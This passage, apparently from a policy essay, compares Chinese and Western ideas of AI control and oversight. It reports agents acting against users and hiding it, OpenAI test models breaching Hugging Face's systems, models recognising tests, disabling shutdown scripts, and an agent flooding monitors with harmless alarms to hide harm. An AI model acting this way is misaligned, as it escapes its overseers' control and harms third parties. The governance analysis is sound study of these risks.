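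A regulator who relies on developers' reports may be misled even if every developer is honest. Suppose developers test 100 models, ten of which have a dangerous hidden tendency, and the tests catch eight of the ten and raise no false alarms. The regulator then receives 92 clean reports, two of which are wrong.

A year later the developers test another 100 models, and ten are again dangerous. These models are better at recognising tests, so the developers catch only three. The regulator receives 97 clean reports, seven of which are wrong. The chance that a model with a clean report is dangerous has risen from about 2 per cent to about 7 per cent, but models seem safer to the regulator because the number of reported problems has fallen from eight to three.

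The regulator would have to find out how good the tests were, perhaps by having outside experts plant known faults in some models and counting how many the developers found. Heavier penalties for lying would not help, because nobody has lied. Xu Lei's exemption from liability could encourage developers to share the faults they know about, but they cannot share faults they have missed.

The state can also test models itself. The British AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes two years of government-led testing of leading models. This gives officials a source of knowledge besides the developers, but it does not protect them from the problem. Taylor and colleagues mention that one of the recent incidents in which an AI system did not behave as intended happened during the institute's own testing.

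Outside assessors often need the developers' help as well. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a risk report by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models. METR documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and some of the agents tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had contributed their most capable internal models and extensive private information. If one of them had refused, METR would have known much less about that company's models.

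Legal responsibility also depends on monitoring, because even the clearest chain of responsibility requires some technical evidence about the model. The legal scholar Christoph Winter warns in the subtitle of *Suspicious Minds* (2026) that AI nobody can monitor "undermines accountability". In the ambulance example, a court could not fairly divide the blame between the ministry and the company if nobody could find out why the model had left the old man waiting.

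### One incident, two readings

In July 2026 OpenAI models under test reached Hugging Face's systems without permission.

On one reading, the failure lay in the firm's control of its model. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Fortune China in *史上首例AI自主入侵事件,能否为推动AI安全监管出台敲响“警钟”?* (2026) that the autonomous AI intrusion should be a wake-up call about loss of control. No person had intended it, and he thought it showed that society still does not know how to build such agents safely.

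OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* describes the failure in similar terms, calling the models' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The company promised stricter requirements for alignment, stronger isolation of its tests, and much more computing power for monitoring chains of thought. This monitoring may become less useful over time if OpenAI's own researchers are right about how models will change as they become more intelligent.

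The other reading attributes the failure to weak state regulation of the firm. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the American law professor Klonick (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to contain its models and exposed another company to harm, with no outside oversight, no duty to disclose the test beforehand and no clear liability. Klonick adds that most existing and proposed AI rules do not cover models that a company uses only internally. In the *Qiushi* essay, Zhong Yan also blamed weak regulation, but as a fault of the American system in particular.

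Klonick also criticises how OpenAI told the story, because a company that says its model was too capable to contain is advertising as well as apologising. Klonick fears that lawmakers who accept this account will concentrate on stopping all-powerful machines rather than on the measures Klonick prefers: mandatory incident reports, independent audits of how companies contain their models, and liability for harm to others.

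Simon Blanchette, who teaches management at McGill University, thinks safety tests like OpenAI's can pass the risk on to people who never agreed to take part (McGill, *OpenAI safety test exposes gaps in AI governance*, 2026). Hugging Face, for example, had no say in how OpenAI designed its test. Blanchette also warns that a legal power to switch off a dangerous model is useless until somebody notices that the model has escaped.

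The two readings describe separate failures. Better containment would probably have prevented this incident, as Klonick argues, but it would not have changed what the models were trying to do. A more capable model might find a weakness that the container's builders missed. Better training might have made the models stop at the boundary, but OpenAI would still have been running a risky test with nobody outside the company checking it.

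A regulator would have learned of the Hugging Face intrusion sooner from the victim than from OpenAI's public statements. According to Klonick, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement about five days before OpenAI publicly said that its models were responsible. OpenAI later published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published an independent one. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) pointed out what OpenAI had still not disclosed.

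The readings do not divide neatly by country. Klonick, in New York, takes the institutional view. Liu Xingliang, a digital economist and researcher at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences in Beijing, told CCTV News that the incident was a natural result of more capable models (*OpenAI承认其模型失控 专家：AI安全治理迫在眉睫*, 2026). Liu compared AI to a clever and energetic employee who finds another route when the usual one is blocked. In Liu's account, such a model is getting better at its work, not becoming more conscious, so people need to teach it which boundaries never to cross. Most alignment researchers could accept this explanation. Liu also wants companies to treat safety as seriously as capability and to test models harder before release.

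Cappos combines the two readings, arguing that models will pursue a goal by any available means unless developers train them not to, and that competition discourages developers from taking enough care.

### Is the contrast overdrawn?

Several of these people do not fit the contrast between Western researchers who study machines and Chinese scholars who study the state, partly because it often compares people in different professions. In *AI as Governance*, the political scientist Henry Farrell urges Western colleagues to study how AI affects markets, bureaucracy and democracy. Chinese scholars of public administration already do much of this work. Comparing them with engineers at Google DeepMind exaggerates the difference between the countries.

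Chinese and Western researchers differ less when they are compared within the same profession. Gao Wen and colleagues wanted to assess a model's capability, motive and behaviour, and Shah and colleagues also test capabilities and try to shape goals. Ling and Ma, like Klonick, want rules for companies, but they trust expert officials more than courts.

Western researchers also see a role for the state. Korinek and Balwit argue that social alignment generally requires intervention from outside the firm, through laws, social norms, markets or the design of technology. Shah and colleagues call technical solutions "only half of the picture" and want common standards to prevent a race to the bottom on safety.

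After the July incident, 1,178 people who work on AI at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed a letter to the American government. They asked it to support an international effort to develop tools for setting the pace of automated AI development, as Zhang Jing (2026) reported in *模型失控引发监管讨论升级，超千名从业者联名签署公开信*. They wanted a pause to be possible but did not ask for an immediate one. The signatories included Anca Dragan, a co-author of DeepMind's approach to safety, and Jakub Pachocki, a co-author of OpenAI's study of chains of thought.

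Some company heads went further. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for an independent agency, like the one that regulates American aviation, with the power to block dangerous models. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed that companies submit their models for review 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of approval.

Western governments have used such powers too. Klonick reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from the public. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress proposed a bill that would require large AI companies to report safety incidents and be able to shut down their systems, and would set penalties of up to $20 million a day.

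However, people can ask the state to act without trusting it. Klonick cites the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who objects that export controls already serve as an off switch for frontier AI and raise serious due process problems. The practitioners who signed the letter may simply have thought that no company would slow down on its own.

Not all alignment researchers assume that developers mean well. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that both misaligned and aligned AGI could lead to catastrophe, since whoever controls an aligned AGI could use it to do great harm. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of misuse, although better techniques need not. They recommend good governance and technical measures that limit the damage an AI system can do.

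*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarises research by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on how a company's leaders could train AI systems that appear to serve the law and the public but are secretly loyal to the leaders. The three researchers consider these leaders the greatest risk, especially if they have already replaced their employees with such systems. The company's delegation to its models would then work perfectly, and the leaders could use the models to take control of the state.

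A company could also gain political power without plotting to seize it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies use their own models internally, describes how a government could come to depend on advanced AI for critical operations and gradually lose political power to the company that controls the AI. Chinese writers on the technological Leviathan have the same fear.

Chinese scholars disagree about how much the state should control. Jiang Xiaojuan leaves most everyday governance to voluntary communities, and Xu Lei wants companies to lead. Practice is also less centralised than outsiders may expect. MERICS, in *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, found a large gap between China's broad ethical principles and the laws and standards needed to apply them. MERICS thought other countries had this gap too, but found it particularly wide in China because the party also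 relies on AI to achieve its own vision of government.

The contrast therefore overstates how much Chinese and Western authors differ in their beliefs about companies and models. It is more accurate for the delegation from the public to the state. American scholars can accuse their own government of abusing its power over AI, and some do. According to Bequelin, China's constitution forbids any challenge to the party's leadership. Chinese scholars who distrust the state may have to leave this delegation out of their work, so published work is weak evidence of whether Chinese scholars think the delegation is sound.

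## Which ideas can be translated, and what is lost?

Chinese and Western authors may agree on more than their publications show, but they can find out only if both understand their terms in the same way. Looking terms up in a dictionary isn't enough to ensure this, since 可控 ("controllable") alone has three senses.

A stricter test of a translation is whether both sides would accept the same evidence that control holds or has failed. Suppose a hotel tells its AI agent to stop ordering towels, but the agent keeps ordering them. If a Chinese regulator and a Western alignment researcher both call this a failure of control, the translation works for this case. If the regulator instead replies that the agent runs on Chinese chips and has passed its security review, the two mean different things by "control".

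Of five pairs of ideas that look alike, only one does well on this test:

| Chinese idea | Western idea | Match | An observation that tests the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 失控 | Loss of control | **Close** | A model disables its shutdown script. Both sides see a failure. |
| 国家能力 (state capacity) | Scalable oversight | **Partial** | Reviewers cannot keep up with what AI agents do. Both see a failure. A ministry closes a large company in a day. Only scholars of state capacity see a success. |
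| 底线思维 (bottom-line thinking) | Capability thresholds | **Partial** | A model could help someone make a nerve agent but refuses. The bottom line holds, but the model has crossed the threshold. |
| 敏捷治理 (agile governance) | Safety policies revised with each model | **Partial** | Users report a fault and the regulator corrects the rule in two weeks. The regulator sees a success, the developer's safety team a failure. |
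| 安全可控 | "Safe" | **False** | A Chinese-made model hides its mistakes. It may still count as 安全可控, but it is not safe. |

How closely 失控 matches "loss of control" depends on which Western definition one uses. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a method from safety engineering to AI, quotes two of them. In the European Union's code of practice, loss of control means people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This is close to the second half of Li Qiang's definition, under which people can no longer oversee a system and intervene. The International AI Safety Report sets a higher bar, requiring "no clear path to regaining control". If a fleet of delivery robots ignored orders for an hour until engineers cut the power, that would probably be a loss of control under Li's and the EU's definitions,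 but it would not meet the report's.

Li complained that Chinese authors had no established definition, and Western authors do little better. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) finds that existing work often does not explain what control is or what people would lose. It also argues that if AI causes enough disruption, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. Chinese authors who write about the technological Leviathan could accept this more easily than the usual story of a machine taking over.

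*Bottom-line thinking* is an official Chinese phrase for preparing for the worst and deciding what must never happen, as Weng Chunlu does for AI disasters. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer must have stronger safeguards. Both set limits, but they may limit different things. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety test by CAICT, the industry ministry's research body. The test listed hazardous chemicals under "content security", along with gambling and pornography, and CAICT later renamed the category "bottom lines/red lines". The testers checked what a model would say, while American officials at the time wanted to know how much a model would help someone build a weapon, compared with what that person could already find online.

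A weak model fails the Chinese test if it repeats a poison recipe from an old textbook, even though it may be far below the American threshold. A strong model passes the Chinese test if it refuses every question about poisons, but anyone who removed the refusals would have an expert assistant.

Red lines that describe what a system does are easier to translate. In March 2024, scientists from China and the West met in Beijing and agreed on a list of red lines that included AI copying itself autonomously and deceiving regulators. *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024) reports that Xue Lan, a Chinese governance scholar, also took part. Investigators from China and the West could look at the same logs to check whether a model had copied itself to another computer without permission.

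Agile governance and developers' safety policies are less alike than their frequent revision suggests. A regulator in Xue's scheme learns from products in use, so a quick correction shows that the system is working. A developer who revises a safety policy for each new model is trying to find faults before release. If users encounter a fault, the regulator can be satisfied with a quick correction, while the developer's safety team still has to work out why it missed the problem.

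The last pair fails as a translation because a product can receive the label 安全可控 for reasons unrelated to how it behaves, such as a secure supply. A translator who writes "safe" conveys only one of the term's several meanings.

### "AI must always remain under human control"

In the official English text of the Shanghai speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), Xi Jinping asked governments to "ensure that AI is always under human control". On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on governments to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The two sentences are almost the same, but nobody could test either, because neither leader said in them who may stop a system, how fast, or on what evidence.

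Suppose an AI agent runs the pumps of a city's heating network. A version that people could test might contain three claims:

- **Who:** The duty engineer at the heating company and the duty officer at the city's safety bureau can each stop the agent without the other's consent.
- **How fast:** Every pump is back under manual control within ten minutes of the order.
- **On what evidence:** One unexplained pressure reading is enough, and nobody has to prove a fault first.

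Inspectors could then hold unannounced drills. If the pumps took half an hour to restart, a Chinese official and an American engineer would both have to accept that the claim was false, whatever they thought of each other's governments.

It is harder to show that the stop works reliably. A stop that failed 14 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing 20 drills in a row (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Twenty successful drills therefore rule out only failure rates above about 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Inspectors would need about 300 successes in a row to rule out a rate above 1 per cent, and no number of drills could prove that the stop always works. The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in a drill as in an emergency, but a model that recognises tests may not.

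Burnham has been a little more specific than Xi about who should control AI, saying that its future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". China's leaders could hardly endorse that phrase as Burnham meant it, but they could agree that each country should name an authority with the power to stop a dangerous system. China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, was vaguer in 2023. In a speech that MIRI quotes, he said that mankind needs "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". Someone would still have to decide who can press it.

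Both leaders want governments to hear of trouble early, but neither says how quickly a system must be stopped. The British government sets deadlines when its aims are clear. For example, its cyber security bill would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

On *evidence*, Xi called for technical monitoring and early warning. Burnham wants people to be able to "tell when it is going wrong and step in", and independent experts to check that developers are managing the risks. These proposals are better starting points for a test because they imply that a developer's own assurance is not enough. But Burnham's advisers doubt that current methods can meet the standard. Britain's AI Security Institute wrote that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham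 warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and those details will matter more than the principle.

"Human control" may also mean more in Chinese than being able to stop an AI system. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS points to an essay that the party's main theory journal published the day before Xi's speech. She writes that the essay, taken at face value, suggests the party is moving towards a wider idea of control that includes preserving people's judgement and power. She contrasts this with the Western emphasis on superintelligence.

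The wider idea would change the verdict on the heating network. If the duty engineer had approved all of the agent's suggestions for five years without reading them, the stop button might still work, but the engineer would have lost the ability to judge the suggestions. Inspectors could also test for this by adding a few absurd suggestions to the queue and counting how many the engineer rejected. Western researchers could use the same test, since they also depend on people who check what AI proposes.

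### Legal power and the ability to use it

Scholars of state capacity have long known that a government can have the right to do something but be unable to do it. People who supervise AI agents can face the same problem, and simple arithmetic shows how large the gap between their authority and their ability can be.

Suppose the agents in a country's online shops take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. A monitoring program flags 90 per cent of the harmful actions and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. The regulator has enough staff to review 1,000 alarms a day.

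True alarms: 100 × 0.90 = 90

False alarms: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

Total: 90 + 9,999 = 10,089

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If the reviewers choose alarms at random and recognise every harmful action they review, they will find about nine (1,000 × 90 ÷ 10,089 ≈ 8.9). The other 91 harmful actions go ahead. Even if the law allowed the regulator to stop any action by any agent, the regulator would stop only about 9 per cent of the harm.

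Some improvements help much more than others:

| Change | Alarms a day | Harmful actions found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,089 | 9 of 100 |
| The monitor catches every harmful action | 10,099 | 10 of 100 |
| The regulator doubles its reviews | 10,089 | 18 of 100 |
| False alarms fall from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent | 1,090 | 83 of 100 |
| The agents do ten times as much, with the same share of harm | 100,890 | 9 of 1,000 |

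A perfect detector finds only one more harmful action, because the reviewers already have more false alarms than they can check. The last row shows why researchers want oversight to be *scalable*. The agents' work grew tenfold with no increase in staff, and the share of harm caught fell from 9 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

The regulator could let the monitor block everything it flags. This would stop 90 harmful actions, but also 9,999 harmless ones, or about 111 for each harmful one. People might accept that for orders of dangerous chemicals, but probably not for orders of clothes.

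Wang Shaoguang and Hu Angang's list of state capacities would not help the regulator much, because more coercion would not help it sort the alarms. Tang Shiping and colleagues' list is more relevant because it adds information gathering, and the regulator lacks information.

But the two ideas also differ. A tax office can audit one company in a hundred and frighten many of the others into paying. An agent does not fear a fine, although the company that trained it may. An agent trying to hide something could also make the regulator's job harder by doing many odd but harmless things. If it set off 10,000 extra alarms a day, the same reviewers would find fewer than five harmful actions. And if the agents' work became too difficult for any reviewer to judge, hiring more reviewers would not help, and a strong state would be no better at checking the work than a weak one.

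Governments can misjudge which of the two they have. The American government used considerable legal power to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models in June 2026. But its centre for testing advanced AI receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth as much as its British counterpart, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Funding is a crude measure, since officials can also draw on other agencies and on the companies. The Chinese counterpart, CnAISDA, seemed to have no budget of its own in mid-2025.

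### Overlap between Chinese and American documents

Siddiqui and colleagues offer broader evidence of what the two countries share. They read 44 policy and corporate documents (30 Chinese and 14 American) in the original languages and sorted 430 passages by the risks and remedies they discussed. They called an overlap strong if nearly all the passages on a subject showed the same understanding, moderate if there were also important differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or priorities.

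The researchers found strong overlap between the countries on two risks: unreliable systems, and users who know too little about the systems they deal with. Most other risks, including bias and dangerous capabilities, had moderate overlap, and privacy had weak overlap. The countries agreed less about remedies, with weak overlap on liability, risk assessment and information disclosure. A regulator would need these tools to enforce any shared idea of control.

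The topic closest to loss of control was models that act autonomously, copy themselves or evade human oversight. The researchers found some concern about this in the Chinese documents, but far more in the American ones. Both sides agreed that developers should test models before release, but they disagreed about what to test for. Chinese evaluations focused more on politically sensitive content, and American ones more on dangers to national security. A model that could write malware but avoided politics might therefore pass in China and fail in the United States.

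Both halves of this comparison are out of date. The researchers collected the documents in April 2024, five months before China published its first AI Safety Governance Framework. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from an order by Joe Biden that Donald Trump has since rescinded. A Chinese standards committee now describes models that disable their shutdown scripts, while Trump has mocked the idea of guardrails. A new comparison might find that the two countries' documents show more equal concern about control, or even that official Chinese documents now discuss it more than American ones.

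Two of the study's researchers judged each case of overlap and settled disagreements by discussion, but they did not calculate how often they had agreed at first. The study also left out think-tank reports and all work by scholars except draft laws. It therefore compares what governments and companies wrote, and cannot show whether Chinese governance scholars and Western alignment researchers understand each other.

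In line with their results, the researchers suggest that experts discuss reliability and robustness in technical standards bodies, as matters of commercial product safety, and leave out national security. Engineers who had agreed on how to measure a warehouse robot's reliability would at least have some practice for agreeing on how to measure whether people can stop it.

### Western essays in Chinese

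Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, studied what happens to Western writing on AI safety when it reaches China. The study, which AI Frontiers published in May 2026, covers 61 mainland Chinese sources that discuss four essays:

- "Situational Awareness", by Leopold Aschenbrenner, which calls for an American state project to stay ahead
- "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, which argues that states may deter one another from building superintelligence
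- "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, which describes a race between the United States and China
- "The Adolescence of Technology", by Dario Amodei, on the risks of powerful AI and how to defend against them

Duff found that 85 per cent of the sources took no position on the essays' claims. Only 43 per cent mentioned competition between the United States and China, although it is a central theme of all four essays. The share was 60 per cent among sources on "AI 2027", whose plot is hard to retell without this competition, and 18 per cent among those on Amodei's essay.

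Passages about the Communist Party lost the most in translation. Amodei had written that the Chinese government might use AI to entrench its rule. One summary mentioned the danger of people misusing AI to seize power, but only in general terms. A headhunting firm's translation changed "CCP" to "large state entities". Wall Street News, a Chinese financial site, published nearly the whole essay but left out the paragraph that named the party as a threat.

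Chinese readers of these versions would learn most of what Amodei thinks about models that escape control, but much less about whose control he fears. He would count a government using AI to make itself impossible to remove as one of his worst cases, yet readers of the softened text might not know that his warning covered their own government.

Officials may not have ordered the cuts. All four essays appear to be freely accessible in China, and some Chinese sources openly discuss the passages about China. Duff therefore thinks individual contributors and editors made most of the cuts themselves, partly from caution and partly because their readers care more about technology than geopolitics.

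Duff calls the coverage serious and sympathetic, and the articles on "AI 2027" and on Amodei's essay probably had more than a million readers each. But a neutral summary shows only that an editor found an essay worth summarising, not that the editor or the readers agreed with it.

The study also covers online media, not scholarship. Most of the best sources were technology accounts on the messaging app WeChat. A political scientist who writes for a CNKI journal may instead read Western work in English, or may not read it at all. All four essays expect superintelligence within a few years, so the results may not apply to technical papers on oversight. Duff plausibly suggests that academics and journalists bring foreign ideas into Chinese regulation, but the study did not trace any of the four essays into regulation.

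### Chinese work in English

Nobody seems to have made a similar count of the Chinese writing on AI control that is available in English. Bit Wise, an anonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, wrote in 2024 that Chinese media quickly translate interviews with people such as Sam Altman and Stuart Russell, while English-speaking audiences seldom engage with Chinese thinkers on AI governance. This matches the general impression, but Bit Wise gave no figures.

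A panel discussion in Beijing that Bit Wise translated shows what English readers miss. Xue defended open-source AI by arguing that people who intend harm will always find a way, so it matters more to build a system that stops them from abusing technology, whether or not the code is open. Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, had heard that 95 per cent of research spending on nuclear power equipment goes on safety, and asked why the share in AI should not be at least 10 or 15 per cent. A machine produced the translation, and a person checked it only for obvious errors.

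English readers also depend on whoever selects the passages they see. MIRI's memo of promising signals from China quotes Xi on loss of control and on keeping AI under human control. It leaves out his next sentence, which objects to countries that overstretch the idea of national security and put their own security above that of others. Michigan Public's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026) opened with that objection. In Shanghai, Xi both warned about losing control of AI and complained about American export controls, but someone who read only the memo or only the start of the news report might think he had come to do just one of these.

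Even the official English of the speech changes some of the meaning. In Chinese, Xi said that China gives development and *anquan* equal weight (发展和安全并重). In English, China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", so development is no longer a separate priority to balance against safety. Xi also asked how governance was to keep up (治理如何跟上) when technology challenges ethics. The official translator wrote "adaptive governance", which is the name of a theory that Hu Dengfeng and colleagues, among others, have developed. An English reader could easily conclude that Xi had endorsed that theory.

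An unofficial translation, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Xi, 2026), which the AI model Claude translated and the newsletter Sinocism edited, is closer on this point. It translates the question as "how is governance to keep up?" It also uses "safety" where the official version uses "security" in Xi's question about algorithms that take part in decisions, because the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either.

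Small errors can also reverse a finding. *Is translation already dead in the AI era?*, an issue of Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, gives an example from a professional translator. An English abstract stated that there was "limited evidence" that bilingual children learn to speak later. A Chinese reader took this to mean there was some evidence, though not much, and both Google Translate and ChatGPT made the same mistake. In academic English, the phrase means the evidence is too weak to support the conclusion.

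Newer models may get that sentence right, but the phrase "limited evidence" is common in reports on AI risk. Suppose American officials use the new incident channel to tell Beijing that they have "limited evidence" that an escaped American model caused a power cut in China. They mean that they cannot support the claim. If the Chinese official on duty reads that there is some evidence, the message will look like an admission that the model was responsible.
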